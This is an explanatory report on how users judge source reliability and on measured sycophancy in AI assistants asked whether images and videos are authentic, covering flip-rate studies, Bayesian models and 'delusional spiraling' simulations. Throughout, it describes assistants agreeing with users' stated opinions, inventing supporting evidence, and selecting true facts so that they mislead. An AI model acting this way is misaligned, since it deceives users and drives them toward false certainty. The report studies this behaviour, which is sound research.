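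Accuracy in this model is a correlation with the truth, *a* for the person's reasoning and α for the source. Bias is a correlation with what one political side would like to be true, *b* for the person and β for the source. The person knows that their reasoning is imprecise, but is certain that it is unbiased. In the simplest version of the model, their trust in the source settles at

$$\text{trust} = \alpha + \frac{b\,\beta}{a}$$

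An unbiased person (*b* = 0) learns the source's true accuracy. For anyone else, the shared bias is divided by *a*, which can make it very large. Someone whose own views are little better than guesses expects even a perfect source to match them only weakly. They therefore take a slightly better match as a sign of much greater accuracy, even when the improvement comes from a shared bias.

The following figures are ours. Two users have an accuracy of 0.2, and their biases are 0.1 to the right and 0.1 to the left. They evaluate three assistants:

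| Assistant | True accuracy | Bias | Right-leaning user's trust | Left-leaning user's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | none | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right-leaning | 0.4 | 0.6 to the right | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Left-leaning | 0.4 | 0.6 to the left | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each user prefers the assistant that shares their bias to the neutral one, even though the neutral one is more accurate. If the user's own accuracy were 0.8, their trust in the like-minded assistant would be only 0.475, and they would prefer the neutral one.

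People are very inaccurate when they judge by eye whether an image is authentic. Das reported 54% accuracy for recent AI images, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08 if half the images were AI-made and people erred equally often in both directions. A bias of 0.04 would then be enough to distort trust as much as in the table. The comparison is rough because the model's quantities are continuous, while a verdict is usually yes or no.

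Consulting more sources does not reliably help. Gentzkow and colleagues find that when people see every source rather than only their favourite, trust and disagreement may improve, stay the same or get worse. Disagreement is generally small when everyone relies on one unbiased source, but it can become large once biased sources are available. The users in our table would not disagree if the neutral assistant were the only one.

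These people update by Bayes' rule, so their disagreement counts as rational polarization in the sense used here. But they assign zero probability to the truth about their own bias, which violates Savage's condition. Gentzkow and colleagues show in an extension of the model that allowing for a very small bias doesn't solve the problem. People also can't stop relying on their own judgment, because without a standard they trust, they could never learn which sources are accurate.

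People can also judge a source by whether its reports match what they expected. In the 2018 simulations by Hahn and colleagues, this helped mainly those who began with accurate background knowledge. It improved both their beliefs and their estimates of the source's reliability. But according to von Sydow and colleagues, errors remained high under many of the conditions tested.

Repeatedly revising trust also makes the order of the reports matter. With fixed trust, a report for the claim and a report against it cancel out, returning the person to their earlier credence. With revised trust they generally don't, so two people who read the same verdicts in a different order can end up with different beliefs. A full Bayesian calculation would give both people the same answer, since the order carries no information in these simulations. Von Sydow and colleagues expect that people who keep their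 trust fixed and talk to nobody would eventually outperform all the others if the source is better than chance. They learn slowly, but no early mistake can change how they read later evidence. The simulations stopped after 50 steps, too early to show this.

### Ten answers are not ten witnesses

Asking one assistant about the same clip ten times gives much less evidence than asking ten independent assistants. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, with a trust of 0.6 and a randomizer that says "real" 90% of the time, one verdict of "real" has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. By our calculation, ten such verdicts in a row from the same assistant have a ratio of only 5.3, even if the randomizer draws a fresh answer each time, because a randomizer that nearly always says "real" would often say it ten times in a row. Ten independent assistants that all said "real" would give a ratio of about 18,000. If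 the single assistant bases every answer on the same web page, the last nine answers add nothing.

Asking again can even reverse a move towards agreement. In the central example, one verdict of "real" moved the believer to 0.94 and the sceptic to 0.50. If the same assistant then says "not real", as Grok did to many people who asked about the airport clip, both users know that it is a randomizer, since a reliable assistant in this model never errs. Neither verdict is then evidence about the clip, so the users return to 0.80 and 0.20. In a long conversation, the assistant may also drift towards the answer the user wants.

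Different assistants can also share errors, because they may have learned from much the same material, and those that search the web may find the same misleading article. In the tests described earlier, all three assistants that NewsGuard tested accepted the video of the Delta passenger, and Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted the fake picture from the Ryanair flight. But these shared mistakes are weak evidence of a common cause, because at the miss rates NewsGuard found for videos without a logo, three assistants with unrelated errors would all miss the same video about 68% of the time.

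Bovens and Hartmann also have a model for sources with a common background, which Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, describe and test. The background is good with probability *u*. Each source is reliable with probability *s* if the background is good and with a lower probability *t* if it is not. For assistants, the background might be a search index that they all use. From these assumptions we can derive the likelihood ratio for *n* assistants that all say "real":

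$$\frac{u\,(s+(1-s)a)^n + (1-u)(t+(1-t)a)^n}{u\,((1-s)a)^n + (1-u)((1-t)a)^n}$$

If *u* and *a* are both 0.5, *s* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.3, each assistant is reliable with probability 0.6, as in the central example. The table compares this case with fully independent assistants and with assistants that all repeat a single page.

| Assistants that say "real" | Independent | Common background | All repeat one page |
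|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 10.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 26 | 4 |

Asking three assistants with a common background is still much better than asking one. But a user who treats them as independent overstates the evidence by a factor of more than two, and a user who doesn't notice that all three are repeating the same page overstates it by a factor of 16.

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch gave 100 people three expert forecasts of an unlikely stock market crash. Trust in the first expert fell after that expert's forecast and recovered as others agreed, as the model predicts. It fell again when participants learned that the experts had all trained in the same school of thought. This last result does not isolate the effect of dependence between the experts, because participants also learned whether the school had a good or bad reputation.

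A later experiment tested dependence separately from reputation. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked 465 people to investigate a warehouse fire. An expert called Eric reported arson. Participants could then choose between Robert, who had read Eric's report, and Jimmy, who had not. Most preferred Jimmy, except when both men worked for different companies from Eric and examined different evidence. In that case, more people thought the two reports equally useful. But Robert's report changed participants' beliefs about as much as Jimmy's did. The researchers suggest this may be partly because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine not having seen it. If people treat AI assistants the same way, they may ask a second assistant for an independent opinion and then give its agreement full weight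 even when it has consulted the same page as the first.

People can also polarize solely because they disagree about which sources are independent. Young, de-Wit and Madsen (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, derive this from a Bayesian model and support it with a preregistered experiment. Participants received conflicting testimony from two groups of sources, and their beliefs could polarize when they differed over which group's members were more independent of one another.

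Our own example shows how this could happen with authenticity verdicts. Three AI assistants call a clip real and three fact-checkers call it fake. Two users start with a credence of 0.50 that the clip is real, and both think that each of the six sources, taken alone, is right 80% of the time. One user believes that the assistants work independently but the fact-checkers all repeat one original report. The combined likelihood ratio is then 64/4 = 16, and this user's credence rises to 0.94. The other believes that the fact-checkers work independently but the assistants all repeat one page, so their credence falls to 0.06. If each user instead suspects only that the group they discount shares a common background, of the strength in the table, they end at 0.71 and 0.29. The two users polarize even though they trust all six sources equally, which could not happen in Henderson and Gebharter's analysis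 of two independent sources.

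## How far do assistants bend toward what the user already believes?

Two people can get different verdicts on the same clip because an assistant is inconsistent, as Grok was about the airport video, or because they phrase the question differently. If a believer writes "this is real, right?" and a sceptic writes "this is fake, right?", a sycophantic assistant may agree with both. Researchers have measured how much a user's stated opinion changes a model's answers to many kinds of question, including questions about pictures.

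### Counting changed answers

The usual test is to ask a model a neutral question, ask again with a user's opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes to match. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) applies this to everyday advice. The researchers first identify which of two stances a model consistently takes on a topic, then ask again as a user who prefers the opposite stance but gives no reason. Because the model has received no new argument or fact, they count a switch as sycophancy.

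The flip rate, or share of changed answers, is hard to interpret, partly because models sometimes change their answers even when nobody objects. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compare each conversation with an otherwise identical one without the user's remark, and count only the difference. They ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven commercial models, using moral dilemmas and arithmetic problems but no images.

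On the moral dilemmas, the models that changed their answers most when a user stated the opposite opinion were mostly different from those that changed most when a user questioned the answer. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5-mini's flip rate by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A model's score for "I think this is fake" is therefore little help in predicting how it would respond to "are you sure?"

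The effect also depends heavily on the model's own uncertainty. An opposing opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate by about 26 points overall, but by 92 points on the ten dilemmas where its neutral answers had been most divided. Claude Opus 5 was not swayed even on such dilemmas. If the same pattern holds for pictures and clips, most assistants will be easiest to sway when they are unsure. But a model that consistently calls a good fake real may be hard to persuade otherwise.

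### Why models agree with their users

Sharma and colleagues gave the standard explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. So do preference models, which companies train to predict those ratings. The training therefore rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

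In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models agree more when they can win approval. They told four recent models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. This suggests that models don't adjust their answers according to who will see them. It doesn't refute the standard explanation that sycophancy comes from training on approval, since that training could make models agree even when no approval is available. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the company's motive for sycophancy does not depend on users rewarding agreement.

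Newer models still show this tendency. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers the models behind the main chat products as of September 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When people asked for advice on a decision, every model gave more considerations for their initial leaning than against it. The study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Its measure is loose, though, because some initial leanings are sensible and deserve more support than opposition.

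Web search does not necessarily help, because a model can accept a user's false premise before it starts searching. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes chatbots that did this and then gathered material consistent with the premise. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at spotting false premises, accepted 20% of them, and GPT-5 accepted 64%. The chatbots in NPR's test mostly resisted leading questions about foreign propaganda, so the rate evidently varies with the model and the material.

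### Opinions about pictures

*PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with about 2,000 questions on 751 images, such as how many people a picture shows. Each question had three versions, one neutral, one with a correct hint ("I see 2 bananas here") and one with a wrong hint. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Neutral | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
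|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73 | 81 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 82 | 67 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65 | 80 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52 | 61 | 46 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 48 | 69 | 28 |

GPT-5's apparent immunity to wrong hints may be a mistake in the published results. Its scores with wrong hints are identical to its neutral scores in all six image categories, but the same paper reports that it abandoned a correct answer on 5% of the questions.

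The hints had the most influence when the images were hard. On visual puzzles, Qwen-VL-Max was right 43% of the time without a hint, 100% with a correct one and 3% with a wrong one. When users gave a hint, its answers therefore added almost no information beyond the hint. But Rahman and colleagues deliberately left out synthetic images, so the benchmark does not test whether a hint affects a model's ability to recognise AI-made pictures.

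Models seem to change their answers less often when they are given text instead of images. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing images with written descriptions. GPT-4o changed 12.4% of its answers with images and 7.5% with descriptions. For the open model InternVL2-Llama3-76B, the figures were 13.1% and 0.1%. But each description contained the correct answer. A model that reads "a boy wearing a blue shirt" doesn't have to work out the colour from the picture. The gap may therefore reflect the clarity of the evidence as much as the difference between images and text.

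Pi and colleagues also tested whether models are easier to sway when the visual evidence is weaker, by reducing images to a quarter or a sixteenth of their original resolution. Flip rates rose for every model, but only by 0.1 to 3.7 points. This suggests that blurry or compressed footage would make an assistant only slightly easier to sway, though the models in this study are now old.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models that write out their reasoning before answering. The questions involved reading clocks, interpreting pathology images, solving problems from mathematical figures and judging photos that invite stereotypes. The researchers kept only questions a model had answered correctly, then pushed a wrong answer in five ways: a bare statement, a belief, a strong conviction, a claim of authority and an appeal to what others think.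 The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed to the wrong one.

| Model | Bare statement with the question | Average of all five, with the question | Average of all five, after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79 | 43 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 40 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67 | 60 | 54 |
| Grok 4.2 | 53 | 37 | 11 |

Bare statements had the most influence on almost every model, and expressions of strong conviction usually had the least. This may be because a bare statement looks like information, while "I'm certain" marks the claim as an opinion. Grok 4.2 was much harder to sway once it had given an answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was easier. Someone who states their suspicion in the first message may therefore get a different verdict from someone who asks neutrally and then objects.

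The models' reasoning shifted toward the user's claim along with their answers. A panel of three of the five tested models checked whether each written explanation deferred to the claim instead of testing it against the image. On the pathology questions, the wrong answer was the opposite of the right one, as it is when someone asks whether a clip is real. When the pressure came after a first answer to these questions, the panel found such deference in up to 96% of cases for the most affected model.

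Islam and colleagues then gave models back the reasoning they had written before the pressure. On the mathematical questions, this restored the correct answer in 79% of the cases where a model had given in. The altered reasoning was therefore helping to produce the wrong answers, not just justifying them afterwards. When an assistant explains its verdict on a photo, the user's own opinion may have shaped its remarks about shadows or hands, so they can't be relied on as an independent check.

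### Captions and labels

Text accompanying an image can have a similar effect even if the user expresses no opinion. In *VisualTrust*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added short on-screen claims to videos and asked eleven models multiple-choice questions about what the videos showed. Average accuracy was 90% without a claim, 99% with an accurate claim and 52% with a misleading one. The misleading claim reversed 43% of the answers that had been correct without it, and almost all the new errors matched the claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant, with 23% of its correct answers reversed.

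The effect depends heavily on the wording. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, paired 499 pictures of strange scenes with sentences describing something more ordinary. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 26% with the picture alone to 8% with a false sentence, although its instructions were to give the picture priority. But when a different model wrote the false sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 68%. The other five models did better with the original false sentences than with no text. Some of that improvement may come from the instruction to favour the picture, which was missing from the picture-only prompt.

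GPT-5.1 could often identify what was in the pictures. Its accuracy rose to 84% when it first described each picture without the false sentence and then weighed that description against the sentence.

Captions contribute less to disagreement between users than the users' own stated opinions do. A misleading caption on a viral clip shifts the assistant's answer in the same direction for everyone who uploads it, so a believer and a sceptic can get the same false verdict. Stating their own opinions makes the assistant's answers to them diverge.

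The study closest to an authenticity test comes from medicine. In *Text Over Image*, Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether chest X-rays and skin images were real or AI-made, and changed only one field in the accompanying record. A note that an AI tool had edited the image reduced accuracy on authentic images by 61 points on average. In one X-ray collection, the medical model MedGemma-27B went from recognising 98% of authentic images to none.

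Adding a note that the image came from a hospital changed the averages little, because many models already called most of the fakes real. When models had correctly identified a fake, they reversed 46% to 75% of those verdicts after seeing the note, depending on the image collection.

These models may have been right to use the notes. If records usually state correctly which tool edited a file, a note naming an AI tool is strong evidence. A user's remark that a picture "looks fake" is usually much weaker evidence, so this study's figures can't be used to estimate how much a user's opinion would sway a model.

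### When the user's opinion is evidence

A user may know something the assistant doesn't. Someone who lives beside the airport shown in a clip can say whether the 
footage matches the real place, and the assistant should change its answer accordingly. A flip rate does not distinguish this from giving in to a baseless opinion.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from a reasonable response to someone's opinion by asking a model for a probability in three versions of the same question. The first gives no opinion, the second gives the opinion of an unnamed third party, and the third attributes that opinion to the user. In our example, a model puts the chance that a negotiation will succeed at 0.60 with no opinion, 0.65 when a third party expects success, and 0.80 when the user does. The rise to 0.65 could be a reasonable response to another person's judgment.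 The further rise to 0.80 depends only on whose judgment it is, so *BASIL* counts it as sycophancy.

The framework's second measure, which needs no third party, compares the posterior a model states with the one Bayes' rule gives. To calculate the latter, the researchers ask the model for its prior and for how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. They tested several models on how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country, and found robust evidence of sycophantic shifts. Among models that already overreacted to evidence, the user's opinion made most less consistent with Bayes' rule. For models that underreact, the same shift can accidentally bring the answer closer to the correct one.

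BASIL may understate sycophancy, as Atwell and colleagues partly acknowledge. A user who mentions only one outside opinion may seem to share it, so assistants could already be deferring somewhat to the user in the third-party version.

Shapira and colleagues reach a compatible result with factual exam questions. The four models followed a false claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but most often when it came from a source that seemed credible. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore interpret factual sycophancy as a failure of a useful ability to weigh claims by their apparent support, in which models give the user's unsupported word too much weight.

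Models that follow the user's suggestions more often also tend to follow a credible source's more often. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestions 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. In half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5's low sycophancy score comes partly from ignoring corrections it should have accepted.

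In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Pi and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained a model to resist misleading opinions about images. The model abandoned 0.6% of its correct answers, down from 13%, but it corrected only 6% of its mistakes after a hint, down from 34%. When they instead trained it to consider whether the user's remark was misleading, it abandoned 3.5% of its correct answers and corrected 29% of its mistakes.

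Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much a user's opinion of a picture should move an assistant. In our example, the assistant starts with a probability of 0.80 that a picture is real, and the user says it is fake. If the user is right 54% of the time, the accuracy Das reported for recent AI images, and is equally accurate on real and fake pictures, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 0.54/0.46, or 1.17, in favour of "fake". The assistant's probability that the picture is real should fall only to 0.77, which doesn't justify changing its verdict.

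But people judge some kinds of images better than others. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), human observers recognised 85% of the AI portraits and 86% of the real ones. If someone that accurate says "fake", the likelihood ratio is about 6, which would lower the assistant's probability that the image is real to 0.40 and justify a new verdict. The assistant's answer would still partly repeat the user's own opinion.

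### The missing test

No published study appears to have asked assistants both "this is fake, right?" and "this is real, right?" about the same photo or video and compared the verdicts. The closest experiments vary a caption or a medical record, or concern facts about a picture other than its authenticity. None of the image studies that vary an opinion or a caption includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. It is therefore unknown how often a current assistant would tell a believer and a sceptic opposite things about the same clip.

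A proper test would need both genuine and fabricated items, and a neutral question as well as the two leading ones. Without the neutral question, sycophancy would be hard to distinguish from a model's general leaning toward one answer. In the portrait study, when no opinion was stated, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" for 87% of all images, and Llama 4 Maverick called nearly all of them real. A suspicious user would often get the answer "AI" from Opus 4.8 whether or not it was sycophantic.

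The test would also have to report the two directions separately. Let *q* be the share of clips that an assistant calls real when asked neutrally. Let *f* be the chance that a sceptic's remark changes "real" to "not real", and *g* the chance that a believer's remark changes "not real" to "real". If neutral answers are stable and a remark that matches the neutral answer never changes it, the two users get opposite verdicts on this share of clips:

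$$q f + (1-q)\,g$$

If *f* and *g* are equal, the share equals the flip rate. The average flip rates for opinions stated with the question in Islam and colleagues' test would make it 17% for Gemini 3 Flash and 60% for Mistral Small 4. These figures are only illustrations, because the test's questions were not about authenticity and the rates cover only answers that were correct to begin with.

When an assistant calls most clips real, as those that miss most fakes probably do, it matters whether sceptics or believers sway it more. Suppose it calls 80% of clips real (*q* = 0.8). If sceptics change a "real" verdict to "fake" half the time and believers change "fake" to "real" a tenth of the time, the two users get opposite verdicts on 42% of clips. If the rates are swapped, the figure is 18%. The more useful number for such an assistant is therefore how often sceptics change its "real" verdicts.

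## What happens when a rational user keeps questioning a sycophantic assistant?

If a user tells an assistant that a clip looks fake and then asks whether it is, the user learns less from the answer "fake" than from "real". How much less depends on how often the assistant echoes its users.

In our own example, a user leans towards thinking a clip is fake. The assistant echoes that leaning half the time, whether or not the clip is real, and otherwise gives a verdict that is right 80% of the time. It answers "fake" with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the clip is fake and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is real. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in favour of "fake", compared with 4 for the same answer from an impartial assistant. The assistant answers "real" only when it is not echoing the user, with a probability of 0.4 if the clip is real and 0.1 if it is fake,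 so disagreement keeps its full ratio of 4 in favour of "real".

A user who is 70% sure that the clip is fake should become 78% sure if the assistant says "fake" and 37% sure if it says "real". A naive user, who assumes the assistant is impartial, becomes 90% sure after hearing "fake". An informed user recognizes that the assistant may be sycophantic and tries to infer how sycophantic it is.

Naive users predictably become too confident in what they already believed. Among clips that users are rightly 70% sure are fake, this assistant answers "fake" 81% of the time. Users who allow for its tendency to echo them are still 70% sure on average afterwards, while naive users are 80% sure on average, though nothing they learned justifies the increase.

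The example assumes the assistant is equally likely to echo on every clip. If it echoes mostly when it is unsure, as Huang and Zhang's results on moral dilemmas suggest, it will disagree mainly when the evidence is clear. A rational user would then give its disagreement a ratio above 4.

Some kinds of sycophancy do no harm to a user who expects them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* describes a model in which the amount of sycophancy makes no difference as long as users anticipate it, because they can decode the information in the answers. For example, if an assistant always reports a probability ten points too favourable to the user's side, the user can subtract the ten points. Echoing the user's opinion is worse because it destroys information. When the assistant calls a clip fake, the user can't tell whether that answer came from the clip or from their own opinion.

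Asking again helps only if the user knows how sycophantic the assistant is. The table gives the combined likelihood ratio when the assistant in our example agrees several times in a row, assuming each answer is an independent judgment.

| Agreements in a row | Naive user | User who knows that half of all answers are echoes | User who thinks the assistant echoes either always or never, with equal probability |
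|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 58 | 1.1 |

For the user in the last column, ten agreements in a row are weaker evidence than one. An honest assistant that is right 80% of the time would probably disagree at least once in ten answers, so ten agreements mostly show that the assistant echoes the user.

### A hundred rounds of conversation

Some people have come away from long conversations with chatbots certain of outlandish things, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model to find out whether sycophancy could do this to someone who reasons perfectly. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

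1. The user states an opinion about a claim, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current credence in it. Someone who is 70% sure that a clip is fake says "fake" 70% of the time.
2. The assistant privately gathers several pieces of evidence about the claim.
3. The assistant mentions one of them. An impartial reply reports a randomly chosen piece truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whatever would most raise the user's credence in the opinion they just stated, whether or not it is true.
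4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A sycophantic assistant has no information about the truth and no fixed position. If the user changes their mind, its answers change to match.

In the simulations, the user starts out 50% sure of each claim, and the assistant gathers two pieces of evidence per round. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true claim and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false claim. They chose these settings arbitrarily but report that the patterns do not depend strongly on them.

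Naive users almost never spiralled with an impartial assistant. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate of spiralling significantly, and 100% sycophancy raised it to one half. At 100%, the replies contain no information about the world, so each user becomes sure of one side or the other, depending on which opinion they happened to express first.

Part of the damage comes from the assistant inventing evidence. To separate this from sycophancy, the researchers also simulated an assistant that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic assistant at every level, because random inventions push the user in both directions, while sycophantic ones reinforce the view the user already leans towards.

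We can work out where that feedback takes over. Let *p* be a naive user's credence in the true claim, and suppose half the replies are sycophantic. A reply then supports the truth with a probability of

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times p = 0.3 + 0.5p$$

More than half the replies will support the true claim only if *p*, the user's credence in it, is above 0.4. A naive user gives each reply a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so one misleading reply lowers their credence from 0.50 to 0.40, and a second lowers it to 0.31. More than half the replies will then support the false claim, and that share grows as the user's credence falls. If fewer than a sixth of the replies are sycophantic, there is no such threshold, and only an unlucky run of evidence can mislead the user.

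Two naive users with the same prior and the same trust in the same assistant can end up certain of opposite things, only because chance gave them different evidence in the first few rounds. Chandra and colleagues' sample conversations diverge this way.

### Misleading people with true facts

Preventing a sycophantic assistant from making things up reduced spiralling among naive users in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, but did not eliminate it. The assistant could report only true evidence but could still choose which piece to mention. At 10% sycophancy, these users still spiralled significantly more often than they did with an impartial assistant.

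Selected facts mislead, even when each one is accurate, because the user mistakes them for a random sample. Suppose the user states the false opinion, and each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting it. An impartial reply then supports the opinion 40% of the time. A sycophantic assistant looks at two pieces and reports a supporting one if there is one, so its replies support the opinion 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time.

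The remedy also weakens as the amount of evidence grows. When there are ten pieces to choose from, the assistant has a 99.4% chance of finding one that supports the false claim, which makes it almost as free as an assistant that invents evidence. A viral clip has many details, so the assistant could point a suspicious user to an odd shadow, then a blurred sign, then an account with few followers, all of which are real but also common in genuine clips.

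Because Chandra and colleagues present their results as graphs, we calculated the following rates ourselves for naive users in the same model. We set no limit on the number of rounds, so the rates within 100 rounds are somewhat lower.

| Share of sycophantic replies | Spirals if the assistant can invent evidence | Spirals if it reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.3% |
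| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

### Users who suspect sycophancy

The other remedy is to warn people that the assistant may be sycophantic. But according to Chandra and colleagues, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose spirals the press described in detail, both came to suspect that their chatbot was flattering them and continued to spiral anyway. To test whether such users are simply reasoning badly, the researchers simulated an informed user who knows exactly how the assistant chooses its replies, including that a sycophantic reply is the one that would most please a naive user. The informed user doesn't know how often the replies are sycophantic, and starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After each reply, they update their beliefs about both the claim and the rate.

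Spiral rates for informed users stayed at roughly 1.5% or below, compared with up to 50% for naive users. On average, informed users also learned how sycophantic their assistant was. But when the assistant could invent evidence and its sycophancy was between 10% and 50%, their spiral rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial assistant. The rate declined once sycophancy reached 60%.

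Informed users are safer with an extremely sycophantic assistant than with a mildly sycophantic one because the extreme one is easier to detect. They express both opinions during a conversation and can compare the replies with what they said. Suppose a user has stated each opinion five times. A fully sycophantic assistant that can invent evidence will have agreed all ten times, which an impartial one would do in about one in 1,250 conversations. An assistant that is sycophantic 20% of the time will have agreed about six times, and an impartial one would agree at least that often in 37% of conversations. We calculated these figures using the model's evidence probabilities. The user cannot tell the mildly sycophantic assistant from an impartial one, so they keep learning from its replies, including the slanted ones.

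Recognizing the assistant's sycophancy protects users from the false claim but doesn't lead them to the true one. In the simulations, users who inferred a high rate of sycophancy discounted what the assistant said, and their belief stayed near 0.50. Two such users who started with different opinions would presumably keep most of their disagreement, but testing this would require a model with more than one user.

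When the assistant could report only true evidence, informed users still spiralled less often than naive ones. Oddly, they spiralled more often than informed users whose assistant could invent evidence, so combining the two remedies worked less well than informing users alone. Their rate of spiralling also rose with sycophancy and was significantly above the impartial baseline from 20% upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective reporting is harder to detect statistically than invention.

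Our arithmetic supports this explanation. A fully sycophantic assistant that has to tell the truth must contradict the user when neither piece of evidence supports what the user said. These contradictions, which make the assistant look more honest than it is, occur 36% of the time when the user states the false opinion and 16% when they state the true one. If the user states each equally often, the assistant agrees 74% of the time. An assistant that could invent evidence would agree that often if it were sycophantic only 48% of the time, which is within the range where informed users have trouble.

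### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, attribute the problem to how the assistant picks its examples. In their model, a user has seen a little evidence and wants to know which of several hypotheses explains it. The user picks a hypothesis with a probability equal to their credence in it, tells the assistant, and asks for more evidence. An unbiased assistant would supply examples from the real world, and the user would gradually settle on the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic assistant instead supplies examples of what the user would see if their hypothesis were true. The user mistakes these for independent evidence and updates on them by Bayes' rule.

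This reasoning is circular, because the assistant assumed a hypothesis to generate the example, and the user then counts the example as evidence for that hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average credence in each hypothesis across many such users does not change when they consult the assistant. Each user nevertheless becomes increasingly certain of some hypothesis.

Suppose the initial evidence justifies a credence of 0.30 in the true hypothesis and 0.70 in a false one. The proof implies that if many users hold long conversations with this assistant, about 30% will become certain of the truth and about 70% certain of the falsehood. Their average credence in the truth will still be 0.30, but users who were all reasonably unsure will have split into two confident groups.

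Naive users would see nothing suspicious in the examples themselves. A user who is 70% confident in a hypothesis gives its predictions a weight of 0.70 when anticipating the next example. The assistant bases its examples on the hypotheses the user states, so it produces them in the same proportion, and each is as surprising as an honest one would have been. Users could notice the pattern only by comparing the examples with the hypotheses they had stated, as Chandra and colleagues' informed users do.

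Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people, using a variant of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". An AI agent running on GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences that followed the rule. After each of the three sequences, participants stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

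Different groups got different agents. One agent chose sequences that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12. Another chose sequences that fitted the rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third took its sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers, and a fourth ran the game with no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| How the agent chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
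|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The agent without instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. The researchers told a fifth agent to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than praise, which did not clearly hold people back.

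Some of the comparisons are weak. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting agents was not statistically significant. More people also dropped out before the final rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%), which could distort the measured changes in confidence. At least part of the random group's large fall in confidence was rational, because the sequences had refuted most people's guesses. It is unclear why the agent without instructions behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths mention that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for verification, or that language models may favour examples that continue a pattern.

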